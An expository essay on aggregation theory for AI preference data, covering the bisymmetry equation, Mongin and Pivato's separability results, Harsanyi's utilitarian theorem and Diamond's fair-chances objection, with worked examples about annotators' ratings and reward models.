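Mongin and Pivato's theorem concerns a single ranking, and whether a group can find some functions that compute it person-first and others that compute it value-first. A developer who already has two procedures needs to know something else, namely whether those particular procedures agree. For two people and two values, they agree on every table if

G(P₁(x₁₁, x₁₂), P₂(x₂₁, x₂₂)) = H(V₁(x₁₁, x₂₁), V₂(x₁₂, x₂₂))

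Mathematicians call this the generalized bisymmetry equation, because it lets the function differ from stage to stage. János Aczél and Gyula Maksa, in *Solution of the rectangular m × n generalized bisymmetry equation* (1996), treated it as equivalent to the economists' problem of consistent aggregation. Maksa (1999), in *Solution of generalized bisymmetry type equations without surjectivity assumptions*, then solved it for all continuous, strictly monotonic functions, and Maksa and Nizsalóczki (2006), in *Quasi-sums in several variables*, gave a shorter proof. If the functions are increasing, the solution gives each cell an increasing function βᵢⱼ such that:

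- each person's overall score Pᵢ is an increasing function of βᵢ₁(xᵢ₁) + βᵢ₂(xᵢ₂)
- each value's group score Vⱼ is an increasing function of β₁ⱼ(x₁ⱼ) + β₂ⱼ(x₂ⱼ)
- G and H both recover these sums, add them up and apply the same increasing function to the total.

The same βᵢⱼ has to appear in the person's score and in the value's score, which makes it easy to test whether two procedures are compatible. Aczél and Maksa applied their results to the Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies powers of the inputs. That function requires the βᵢⱼ to be logarithms, but adding up labor across firms requires them to be linear. Adding up even one input is therefore incompatible with Cobb-Douglas production. Similarly, if each annotator's overall score is a geometric mean of several values, a developer can't get the group's result from a plain average of the helpfulness scores, however the other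 values are pooled.

Ann and Ben's person-first ranking is additive, so it must also be possible to compute it value-first. One way is to count each person's score in proportion to their weight, as before, and Maksa's solution shows that this is essentially the only way. The group therefore has to use the personal weights when it pools each value. This makes the pooled helpfulness score an odd measure, because it would change if Ann and Ben swapped weights but kept their scores.

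The competing ranking, which averaged each column and gave the two values equal weight, is also additive. The group could compute it person-first by having both Ann and Ben weight each value at 0.5, although neither of them holds those weights. The two rankings therefore come from additive rules with different weights, and a preference for additive rules doesn't settle which one to use. A group that multiplies people's totals, by contrast, couldn't compute its ranking value-first with any choice of weights.

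Many developers would rather pool every value in the same way and not keep track of who cares about what. Mongin and Pivato's main theorem shows what this assumes. Suppose the group ranks columns by the same standard for every value. If it prefers 10 for Ann and 0 for Ben to the reverse on helpfulness, for example, it must have the same preference on caution. The sum then takes the form

Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢⱼ)

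Each person can have their own function uᵢ, but the weights pⱼ on the values are the same for everyone. A developer who uses one pooling rule for all values and wants the result to respect each person's preferences is therefore assuming that people agree on how much each value matters. The importance ratings in PRISM suggest that they often don't. If the columns are possible states of the world instead of values, the pⱼ become probabilities that everyone shares, and the theorem includes the economist John Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities as a special case.

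### Rules that escape

The rule that ranks options by their lowest cell can be computed in both orders, but it isn't a sum. In a table of zeros, raising any single cell to 1 leaves the minimum at 0. If the rule were a sum of one function per cell, each function would therefore have the same value at 0 and 1, and raising all four cells to 1 would change nothing, but it actually raises the minimum to 1.

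The minimum is an exception to the additive requirement because it isn't strictly increasing. Its rows and columns are only weakly separable, meaning that improving a person's row never makes the option worse but may not make it better. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's result about overlapping sets fails under this weaker kind of separability. The minimum has a serious drawback, since a group that uses it has to ignore every improvement outside the lowest cell.

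A rule that ranks options by their lowest cell could use the other cells to break ties, starting with the second lowest. This rule has separable rows and columns and rises with every cell, but it isn't continuous. An option with 0.01 in all four cells ranks above one with 0, 10, 10 and 10. It still ranks above if the 0.01 shrinks to a millionth, but at exactly 0 it ranks below.

A simpler lexical rule ranks answers by total caution and uses total helpfulness only to break ties. A group can compute it in either order if it keeps two numbers at each stage. The rule still adds up scores, but in effect it gives helpfulness an infinitely small weight compared with caution. Li and colleagues point out that Pivato and Tchouantez (2024) extended the theory to number systems that contain infinitely small quantities, replacing continuity with a weaker condition. So Mongin and Pivato's theorem does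 not apply to this rule, but the rule is additive in a broader sense.

Some rules must be continuous even if continuity isn't assumed. *On regularity-free characterization of bisymmetric means* (Kiss and Okamura, 2026) considers a single rule that a group uses at every stage. If the rule is strictly increasing, gives the same result by rows and by columns, and returns x whenever all the inputs are x, then it must be continuous and a weighted average of transformed scores. *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations* (Kiss, 2026) shows that a rule that isn't an average can meet the first two conditions without being continuous. One example, for scores above 1, adds two scores, adds half a point for each score of at least 1.5, and subtracts half a point. The result jumps when a score reaches 1.5, but the order still makes no difference. This rule is also a sum of transformed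 scores, but the transformation has a jump.

Limiting which tables can occur offers another way out. Suppose a group always gives two thirds of the weight to the lower of two scores and one third to the higher, whether it is combining values or people:

| | S: value 1 | S: value 2 | T: value 1 | T: value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Option S gets 2 in both orders. Option T gets 2 in the person-first order but 2.33 in the value-first order. In S, person 1 has the lower score on each value, and value 1 has the lower score for each person. For every table with this pattern, the rule gives the four cells weights of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, so it is an ordinary weighted sum. In T, the lower scores don't follow this pattern, and the weights depend on the order.

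Kocsis (2009), in *Solution of a bisymmetry equation on a restricted domain*, studies two-by-two tables that follow this pattern. The problem arose in work on rank-dependent utility, where an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. Kocsis finds that two averaging rules give the same result in either order only if each is a weighted average of transformed scores. The theorem as printed allows the two rules to use different transformations, but the transformations have to match. For example, suppose one person scores 1 and 4 on two values and the other scores 4 and 4. Using a plain average over values and a geometric mean over people gives 3.16 if we combine each person's scores first, and 3 if we combine the scores on each value first.

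More generally, Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, warns that researchers have underestimated how hard it is to prove such results for limited sets of tables. Li and colleagues doubt that limiting the tables is a convincing solution, because conditions that seem right in principle should hold for every possible table. This doubt is especially serious for reward models, since training pushes an AI toward answers that no annotator has scored.

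### Is there really no middle ground?

When there is only one kind of thing to combine, such as people with one score each, theorists can give up full separability, so that a rule can favor the worst-off or avoid risk, but still require that raising any single score is an improvement. Li and colleagues call this compromise the middle ground. Their central claim, from January 2026, is that it doesn't exist when there are two or more kinds of things to combine. A group that wants interactions between cells has to give up either separable rows or separable columns. If a table has as many rows as columns, keeping either kind of separability rules out at least half of all possible interactions, and each kind rules out every interaction that the other allows.

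Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics has been known since Nataf. Their contribution is to trace many separate debates to it, including disputes about fairness under risk and about how to pay people in experiments. But the theorem they rely on assumes continuous scores, so it doesn't cover majority votes, one of their examples. Majority votes need a separate result like Nermuth's.

Li and colleagues conclude that a group has to choose between two routes, the two orders of aggregation, but it could also calculate both results and average them. In the earlier example, with the rule "sum the values, take the worst-off person", P got 1 in the person-first order and 0 in the value-first order, so its average is 0.5, while Q gets 0.6 either way. Li and colleagues say that their two routes are the only tractable ones, but a computer could easily do this calculation. A better objection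 to averaging the two results is that it can lose both kinds of separability. Here it picks Q, although both people have higher totals under P.

To help with the choice, Li and colleagues rank the dimensions by how plausible separability is, other things being equal. They put risk (known probabilities) first, then ambiguity (unknown probabilities), then people, then points in time. Risk and ambiguity both involve states of the world, which rank highest because only one state will happen, so they can't physically affect each other. The economist Paul Samuelson doubted separability for uncertain outcomes in 1950, but by 1952 he had accepted it because such outcomes are mutually exclusive. People come before points in time because two people in different places are less likely to affect each other than one person's experiences at different times.

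This ranking favors combining people within each state before averaging over states. Li and colleagues use it to side with the philosopher John Broome against the economist Peter Diamond in a dispute about fair chances. But the argument from physical interaction is insufficient, because a group might care about how evenly it spreads chances among people even though only one state will occur, just as it might care about inequality between people who never meet. Li and colleagues call their ranking "unavoidably informal" and accept that other arguments can override it.

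Asking people which order seems right may not settle the matter either. Li and colleagues recommend displaying a table row by row to encourage people to treat the rows as separable, or column by column to encourage the opposite. If the display affects people's answers, a survey's support for one order could partly reflect how the researchers drew the table.

The ranking does not determine how people and values compare. Li and colleagues consider attributes less separable than uncertain states, but otherwise let their place in the ranking depend on what the attributes are. Mongin and Pivato recall an old objection from economics that additive preferences over goods rule out complements, which are goods worth more together than apart. Values can be complements too. Clarity, for example, may be worth more in a relevant answer.

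Suppose a group scores answers by multiplying relevance by clarity. Ann gives an answer 10 for relevance and 0 for clarity, and Ben gives it 0 and 10. In the person-first order, both products are 0, so the average is 0. In the value-first order, both averages are 5, so the product is 25. If the scores are personal stakes, 0 is the better result, since the answer was relevant to Ann but she couldn't follow it, and Ben could follow it but had no use for it. If the scores are judgments about the same two features of the answer, Ann and Ben disagree, and it makes sense to estimate each feature from both opinions before multiplying. The value-first order is then better, even though it gives 25 to an answer that neither of them rated above 0 overall.

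## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding

If a group wants the order of aggregation not to matter, it has to use an additive rule, but that is only a reason of convenience for adding up people's scores. The economist John Harsanyi offered a better reason, based on the theory of risk, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He argued that a group has to add up its members' utilities if the members and the group all judge risks consistently and the group respects the Pareto principle.

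### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Everyone ranks the same lotteries, so everyone accepts the same probabilities. There are three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.

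Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms. The ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change which of them is better. Continuity means that if three lotteries run from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst beats the middle one, and another loses to it. A ranking that satisfies these axioms orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is fixed except for its zero and its unit.

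Now pick any such utility functions, u₁ to uₙ for the people and U for the group. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the conclusion as follows. There are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that

U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The signs of the weights depend on the version of the Pareto principle. The version above covers only indifference, so a weight can be negative. Danan and colleagues note in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem* that the weights are non-negative if the group must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does. If the group must strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

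Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Set Ann's and Ben's utilities to 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best, and write (s, t) for an outcome with utility s for Ann and t for Ben. Let the group's utility of (0, 0) be 0. Then compare two lotteries:

| | Probability ½ | Probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Together | (s, t) | (0, 0) |
| Apart | (s, 0) | (0, t) |

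Ann has an even chance of s or 0 in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of t or 0 in both. Neither has any reason to prefer one lottery, so by the Pareto principle the group is indifferent as well. Its expected utilities are therefore equal, and after doubling both sides we get

U(s, t) = U(s, 0) + U(0, t)

The group's utility has now split into a part for Ann and a part for Ben. To find Ann's part, recall what her utility numbers mean. She is indifferent between an outcome with utility s and a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise. If Ben gets 0 in either case, the group must be indifferent too, so U(s, 0) = s × U(1, 0). The same reasoning works for Ben, and the result is

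U(s, t) = s × U(1, 0) + t × U(0, 1)

Ann's weight is the group's utility when she gets her best outcome and Ben gets his worst.

This proof assumes that every combination of outcomes is possible, including (s, 0) and (0, t). Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, since ethics can consider cases that are merely possible. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves the theorem without this assumption, using a separating hyperplane, a flat surface that divides one set of points from another.

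Without free combination, however, the weights may not be unique. In an example from Fleurbaey and Mongin, a third person, Cal, has a utility that is always twice the sum of Ann's and Ben's. A group that maximizes 2u(Ann) + 2u(Ben) then ranks lotteries exactly as Cal does. One could equally describe it as maximizing Cal's utility alone, or even 4u(Ann) + 4u(Ben) − u(Cal). Nobody could tell from the group's ranking how much each person counts.

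### How much each person counts

Even when the weights are unique, they are unique only for a given choice of units. Suppose Ann prefers answer A to answer B by 2 points and Ben prefers B by 3. With equal weights, B wins. Doubling all of Ann's utilities leaves her preferences among lotteries unchanged, but now A wins by 4 to 3. To keep its original ranking, the group must halve her weight. The theorem therefore requires some weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Ben's.

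Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons of utility between people. John Broome thought that it did, while Richard Jeffrey thought that we can derive the comparisons from a group's ranking if we judge that ranking fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a third view, that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. On this view, the weights convert each person's utility into the group's utility, much as prices convert apples and hours of labor into money. Harsanyi himself held that a rational and impartial person must act as if comparing utilities, even without enough facts to do so objectively.

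Giving everyone equal weight requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility can then be put on a common scale, but the principle makes sense only if well-being is already comparable between people.

A developer can't avoid this decision by rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1. That counts the gap between Ann's worst and best answers as much as the gap between Ben's, even if Ben's health is at stake and Ann is only mildly curious.

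### Adding twice

Harsanyi combined people's utilities, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the u's stand for. One lottery can be better than another on accuracy, just as it can be better for Ann. If we replace people with values, a person's utility becomes a weighted sum of value scores. If we then apply the theorem again to combine the people, the group's utility is a weighted sum of those sums.

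Suppose that everyone accepts the same score vⱼ for an option on value j, and that person i gives that value the weight wᵢⱼ. Then

Σᵢ aᵢ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ) = Σⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ) vⱼ

The left side is the person-first order and the right side is the value-first order. If Ann and Ben both score an answer 8 for helpfulness and 4 for caution, their overall scores are 7.6 and 4.4, which average 6. Their weights average 0.5 for each value, and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 is also 6.

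The formula also determines the group's weights on the values, which the value-first order would otherwise have to take from another source. The group's weight on helpfulness must be the sum of the personal weights on it, each multiplied by how much that person counts. If Ann counts twice as much as Ben, helpfulness gets a weight of about 0.63 and the answer's score rises to 6.53 in both orders. A committee that chose the value weights independently would override somebody's preferences or change how much people count.

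The unit problem returns here in a less obvious form. Ann's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 represent the same preferences as weights of 9 and 1, so making everyone's weights add up to one is a substantive choice about how much each person counts.

The double application needs all of the following:

- Rankings of lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms on each value, for each person overall, and for the group.
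- If two lotteries are equally good on every value, each person finds them equally good overall.
- If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- Everyone gives each option the same score on each value.

### Are values like members of a group?

The second premise on this list is the Pareto principle with values in place of people, and it is much less plausible than the original. The two lotteries in the proof show why if the numbers stand for an answer's relevance and its clarity. "Together" gives an even chance of an answer that is fully relevant and clear, (1, 1), or one that is neither, (0, 0). "Apart" gives an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each value has an even chance of being 1 or 0 in both lotteries, so the premise requires indifference between them. But someone who can use only an answer that is both relevant and clear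 gets a usable answer half the time from "Together" and never from "Apart".

This person can still be perfectly consistent about risk. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, developed utility functions for such cases. With relevance r and clarity c on scales from 0 to 1, a simple one is

u = k₁r + k₂c + k₃rc, where k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 1

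It applies when the way a person ranks lotteries over one value doesn't depend on the fixed level of the other. This condition is fairly strong, but it still allows the last term, which lets the two values interact. If k₁ and k₂ are each 0.2 and k₃ is 0.6, "Together" has an expected utility of 0.5 and "Apart" only 0.2. A negative k₃ reverses the preference. For example, if either of two safeguards would prevent the same harm, having both is worth little more than having one. With k₁ and k₂ each at 0.9 and k₃ at −0.8, "Apart" gets 0.9, because one safeguard always works, while "Together" still gets 0.5. Only a person with k₃ = 0, who simply adds the two values, is indifferent.

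So the expected utility axioms don't make a person add up values. The Pareto principle would have to do that, and the usual defense of it doesn't carry over from people to values. Harsanyi defended it as a form of individualism, on which what is good for a group depends only on what is good for its members, and there is no "superindividual state" with interests of its own. A person's values, by contrast, belong to someone who has to live with the combination. Values such as relevance and clarity have no welfare, so it would be strange to be fair to them at the reader's expense.

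Some values do come close to the additive case. If a user asks for a recipe, its cost and cooking time may matter independently. A developer could check this by asking people to choose between lotteries like "Together" and "Apart", which tests it more directly than asking how important each value is.

Interactions between values don't always make the order matter, though. Suppose Ann's coefficients on relevance, clarity and their interaction are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, while Ben's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If they agree on an answer's relevance and clarity, the group can average their coefficients to get 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, then apply these to the agreed scores. The result equals the average of Ann's and Ben's utilities. When people agree on the scores, pooling them first loses nothing, whatever formula comes next. Each person's utility must be additive across values only when the scores differ, as they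 did when multiplying relevance by clarity gave 0 in one order and 25 in the other.

### Expected utility as a conclusion

Many decision theorists doubt that rational people have to maximize expected utility, so Harsanyi's first two premises may be too strong. Mongin and Pivato show that weakening them does little to help a group avoid adding utilities. They apply their theorem about tables to people and possible states of the world, and they replace the expected utility axioms with two modest requirements. Improving the result in one state without changing the others must make a prospect better, and the group must rank results the same way whichever state occurs.

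They combine these requirements with continuity and with the Pareto principle, applied both ex ante (to people's prospects) and ex post (to the outcomes in each state). Together, these conditions imply the sum from their main theorem, with shared probabilities as its weights. Each person and the group therefore maximize expected utility, even though the conditions did not assume it.

Mongin and Pivato call this finding "ambivalent". It strengthens Harsanyi's argument by starting it from assumptions that are easier to accept, but it also makes the argument inseparable from expected utility. Suppose Ben, facing two equally likely states, always gives two thirds of the weight to the worse one. He satisfies the modest requirement about improving a single state, and some theorists would call him rational. Yet no group ranking can respect Ben's preferences about prospects and also meet all the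 other conditions. Someone who already accepts expected utility will see this result as a proof that groups should add, while someone who sympathizes with Ben will see it as an impossibility and conclude that one of the other conditions must be rejected. Mongin and Pivato leave open one less obvious option, which is to let the group's ranking of results depend on the state.

The assumption that everyone shares the same probabilities is just as hard to drop. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social preference under twofold uncertainty*, point out that Harsanyi built it in by giving everyone the same lotteries. When people have different beliefs, his premises generally conflict with one another.

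### Does the sum measure welfare?

Utilitarians want to maximize the sum of people's well-being, and Harsanyi believed his theorem showed why they should. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem yields "only linearity". Utility in the theorem is a number built from a person's choices among lotteries, and it may not measure how well the person's life is going.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with square roots. Suppose people are averse to risk in their own well-being, so that their utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In another, one has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is the same in both, but total utility is 4.47 in the first and 3.16 in the second, so a group that follows the theorem prefers the equal outcome. The group therefore gives priority to people who are worse off, which is the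 position of a rival to utilitarianism. On this reading, the theorem ties the group's attitude toward inequality to its members' attitude toward risk, and it supports utilitarianism only if people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. That is hard to believe at first sight, because a risk-neutral person would be indifferent to an even-odds gamble that either doubles or destroys everything good in their life.

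John Weymark added the more technical objection that the axioms concern only which lottery is better, and using expected utility to represent that ranking is a convention. Replacing every utility number with its cube would describe the same preferences, but the group's function would no longer be a plain weighted sum. The linear form therefore can't have ethical significance by itself.

Harsanyi rejected this objection. He thought that if the group acts on a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Later writers gave better replies to the objection.

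In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves questions whether there was a separate scale of well-being for Harsanyi to get wrong. Movers fitting cubic boxes through doors can all tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the side, the face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. Harsanyi could then choose the scale that lotteries provide and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. She accepts that he established only weighted utilitarianism, which leaves open how much each person counts. Her reply works only if no other scale has a better claim to measure well-being. Someone who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure, and that pleasure has natural units, will still side with Sen.

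Fleurbaey and Mongin take up Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of utility to add up. They introduce an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no view about risk. At first, they assume only that each person's welfare and lottery utility rank riskless outcomes in the same order. They then suppose that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the extended ranking maximizes a weighted sum of lottery utilities, but it also still ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. If people's situations vary enough, one ranking can follow both sums only if each person's welfare is a linear function of their lottery utility. Any other group that satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then maximize a weighted sum of welfare.

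The argument depends mostly on the supposition about extending the ranking, which fails in the square-root example. There, the old-fashioned utilitarian finds (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good. No positively weighted sum of square roots can rank all three equally, because ranking the last two equally requires equal weights, and equal weights favor the first. Fleurbaey and Mongin have therefore shown that utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's premises can't also accept Sen's gap. A utilitarian who is convinced that people may reasonably be averse to risks to their well-being has to give up one of those premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are answering Sen, not proving utilitarianism.

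John Broome and Mathias Risse based a third reply on measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but denies that it settles the ethical question. A decade later, Mongin and Pivato still described the debate as unsettled.

### The theorem in arguments about AI

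Several writers on AI alignment have used the theorem to argue that an AI serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) cites Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) and Abram Demski (2018) as examples. The argument is attractive because its premises look like minimum standards. An AI that breaks the expected utility axioms seems irrational, and one that breaks the Pareto principle passes up an option that everyone prefers.

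Critch and Russell (2017) stress a limit of the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*. When people, companies or states jointly build an AI to act for them, the fixed weighted sum that Harsanyi recommends generally isn't Pareto optimal if the parties have different beliefs. Each party expects its own predictions to come true, so all of them can prefer an AI that gradually gives more weight to whoever predicts better. A companion paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), recovers Harsanyi's fixed weights as the special case in which the parties have the same beliefs.

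Another argument needs no premise about the group's rationality. *A fungibility theorem*, an online post, considers the policies an AI could follow and the expected utility each policy would give each person. If the AI can also randomize between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of these utilities with non-negative weights. Suppose three policies give Ann and Ben utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). The third maximizes the weighted sum if Ann's share of the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the first, which gives Ben nothing, does so if her share is 0.6 or more. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any Pareto-optimal policy, and the weights can change from one set of policies to the next. This gives much less guidance than Harsanyi's theorem, which requires a single set of weights for every choice.

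Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the use of preference aggregation in alignment on practical, political and foundational grounds. Their practical criticism is that developers often misapply it. They argue that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may often do better with a non-utilitarian rule.

The data developers collect give one reason to take this seriously. Ann gave answers A, B and C overall scores of 9, 6 and 1. For these to be utilities in Harsanyi's sense, she would have to be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 5/8 chance of A and a 3/8 chance of C, because 5/8 × 9 + 3/8 × 1 = 6. Developers don't ask annotators about lotteries when they collect ratings. If Ann would prefer B to that lottery, B's utility for her is higher than 6 on this scale, and the theorem doesn't support adding up the raw scores.

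The theorem has also been used to argue against building a concern for equality into an AI. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies it to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post treats the axioms as so basic that an intuition in favor of a "term for equality" should give way when they conflict. A sum of utilities can reflect part of that intuition, since an extra hour of help may be worth more to someone who has had little, but it can't reflect a concern for how utility itself is distributed. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the axioms or the intuition is wrong, though. Someone who is more confident that fairness matters than that groups must satisfy the independence axiom can reject the axiom for groups instead, as the economist Peter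 Diamond did in 1967.

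## Diamond's objection: fair chances and fair outcomes

Peter Diamond's two-page comment on Harsanyi argues against Harsanyi's sum using an example with only ones and zeros. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that the economist Robert Strotz had already used this example, or a similar one, to raise a paradox about just income distributions.

A coin will land heads or tails, and a good is worth 1 to anyone who gets it. The columns of the table are now states of the world instead of values:

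| | Fixed: heads | Fixed: tails | Apart: heads | Apart: tails | Together: heads | Together: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Diamond compared "Fixed", which gives the good to Ann however the coin lands, with "Apart", in which the coin toss determines who gets it. John Broome later compared "Apart" with "Together", in which either both people get the good or neither does. "Apart" and "Together" are the two lotteries from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, with s and t both equal to 1.

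If Ann and Ben count equally, the expected total is 1 for all three options, so a group that follows Harsanyi is indifferent among them. Diamond thought the group should prefer "Apart" to "Fixed", because "Apart" gives Ben a "fair shake".

### What each preference breaks

Suppose the group is impartial, so it doesn't care whether Ann or Ben gets the good. "Fixed" and "Apart" have the same column for heads, and their columns for tails differ only in who gets the good. If the group can rank the columns for tails without looking at heads, it must therefore be indifferent between the two options. Diamond's group does look at heads, since it wants whoever would lose on heads to win on tails.

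Diamond's preference therefore violates Harsanyi's premise that the group follows expected utility theory, specifically the sure-thing principle, under which a group comparing two options ignores any state in which they have the same result. Li and colleagues point out that the preference also makes even a single state inseparable from the others. Most rivals of expected utility theory still require each single state to be separable, so the group can't accommodate Diamond just by adopting one of them for its own ranking. The preference doesn't violate the Pareto principle, since Ann prefers "Fixed" and Ben prefers "Apart".

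In Broome's case, by contrast, each person's chances are the same under "Apart" and "Together", so the Pareto principle requires the group to be indifferent between them, as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. But people are certain to end up equal under "Together" and unequal under "Apart". A group that prefers "Together" for this reason breaks the Pareto principle but can keep its states separable.

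So far, the group has only broken a tie. With other numbers, a concern for equal outcomes can override a preference that everyone shares, as in an example from Mongin and Pivato:

| | Wide: heads | Wide: tails | Narrow: heads | Narrow: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 81 | 25 | 64 |
| Ben | 81 | 9 | 64 | 25 |

Each person's expected utility is 45 from "Wide" and 44.5 from "Narrow", so both prefer "Wide". Suppose the group judges each state by adding the square roots of people's utilities, which favors equality. However the coin lands, "Wide" gets 3 + 9 = 12 and "Narrow" gets 5 + 8 = 13, so the group chooses "Narrow" against both people's wishes.

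### Chance first or people first

The two cases correspond to the two orders of combining people and chance: ex ante, with chance first, and ex post, with people first. Suppose the group takes a plain average over states but a power mean with exponent 1/2 over people, so that it cares about equality:

| | Harsanyi's average | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Apart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
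| Together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ex ante order matches Diamond's judgment but ranks "Apart" and "Together" equally, because Ann's and Ben's chances are the same in both. The ex post order matches Broome's judgment but ranks "Fixed" and "Apart" equally, because each produces one winner and one loser in every state.

The two orders can also rank policies in opposite ways. In an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives Ann 3 and Ben 1 for certain, while another gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other, decided by a coin flip. The second policy has more equal prospects, with an expected value of 2 each, but the first has more equal outcomes. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the first, because they think policymakers should look to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

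The choice matters for public safety. In 1968 Thomas Schelling observed that people will pay much more to rescue identified victims than to prevent deaths among strangers, even when prevention saves more lives. Fleurbaey explains this partly by the order of aggregation in *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006). A rescue narrows the gap between the victims' risk of death and everyone else's, so it looks good ex ante. A group that evaluates outcomes ex post and wants to minimize deaths chooses whichever program saves more people.

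Many people rank "Together" above "Apart" and "Apart" above "Fixed", but neither order of aggregation gives this ranking. Averaging the ex ante and ex post results gives it, with scores of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25. Another method, by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, applies several sets of weights to the cells and keeps the lowest weighted average. With the weights that Mongin and Pivato choose as an illustration, the three options get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. But the weights have no obvious meaning, so it is hard to say why a group should use one collection of them rather than another.

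### People, values and states

If options also differ on several values, each option needs a three-dimensional table. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a health grant and an education grant, and there is one of each. The group can let the winner of a coin toss take both grants, let the coin decide who gets which, or always give Ann the health grant and Ben the education grant:

| Option | Person | Heads: health | Heads: education | Tails: health | Tails: education |
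|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes both | Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed split | Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are six orders in which to combine three dimensions. "Ex ante" says only that chance comes before people, and "person-first" says only that values come before people. If the group adds up the values, averages over chance and again uses a power mean with exponent 1/2 for people, the six orders give four sets of results:

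| Order | Winner takes both | Swap | Fixed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and chance (either first), then people | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Values, then people, then chance | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance, then people, then values | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| People, then values and chance (either first) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two groups can therefore both judge fairness ex ante and still disagree. A group that compares people's overall prospects accepts the fixed split, because Ann and Ben each get one grant. A group that compares their chances of each grant separately sees two unfair allocations, one favoring Ann and the other favoring Ben.

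The theorem about additive rules makes this choice hard to avoid. Li and colleagues note that it extends to more than two dimensions, so a group that treats people, values and states as separable must add up transformed cells. The theorem also applies when each cell holds a list of numbers. Suppose a group agrees with Diamond and gives up only the separability of states. Each cell can then list one person's results on one value in every state, and the group must score each cell and add up the scores. It therefore has to judge the chances of each grant separately, and if it wants to toss a coin for a single grant, it will prefer "Swap" to "Fixed split". To be satisfied with fair overall prospects, it must also give up the separability of values, so that who should get the health grant can depend on who gets the education grant.

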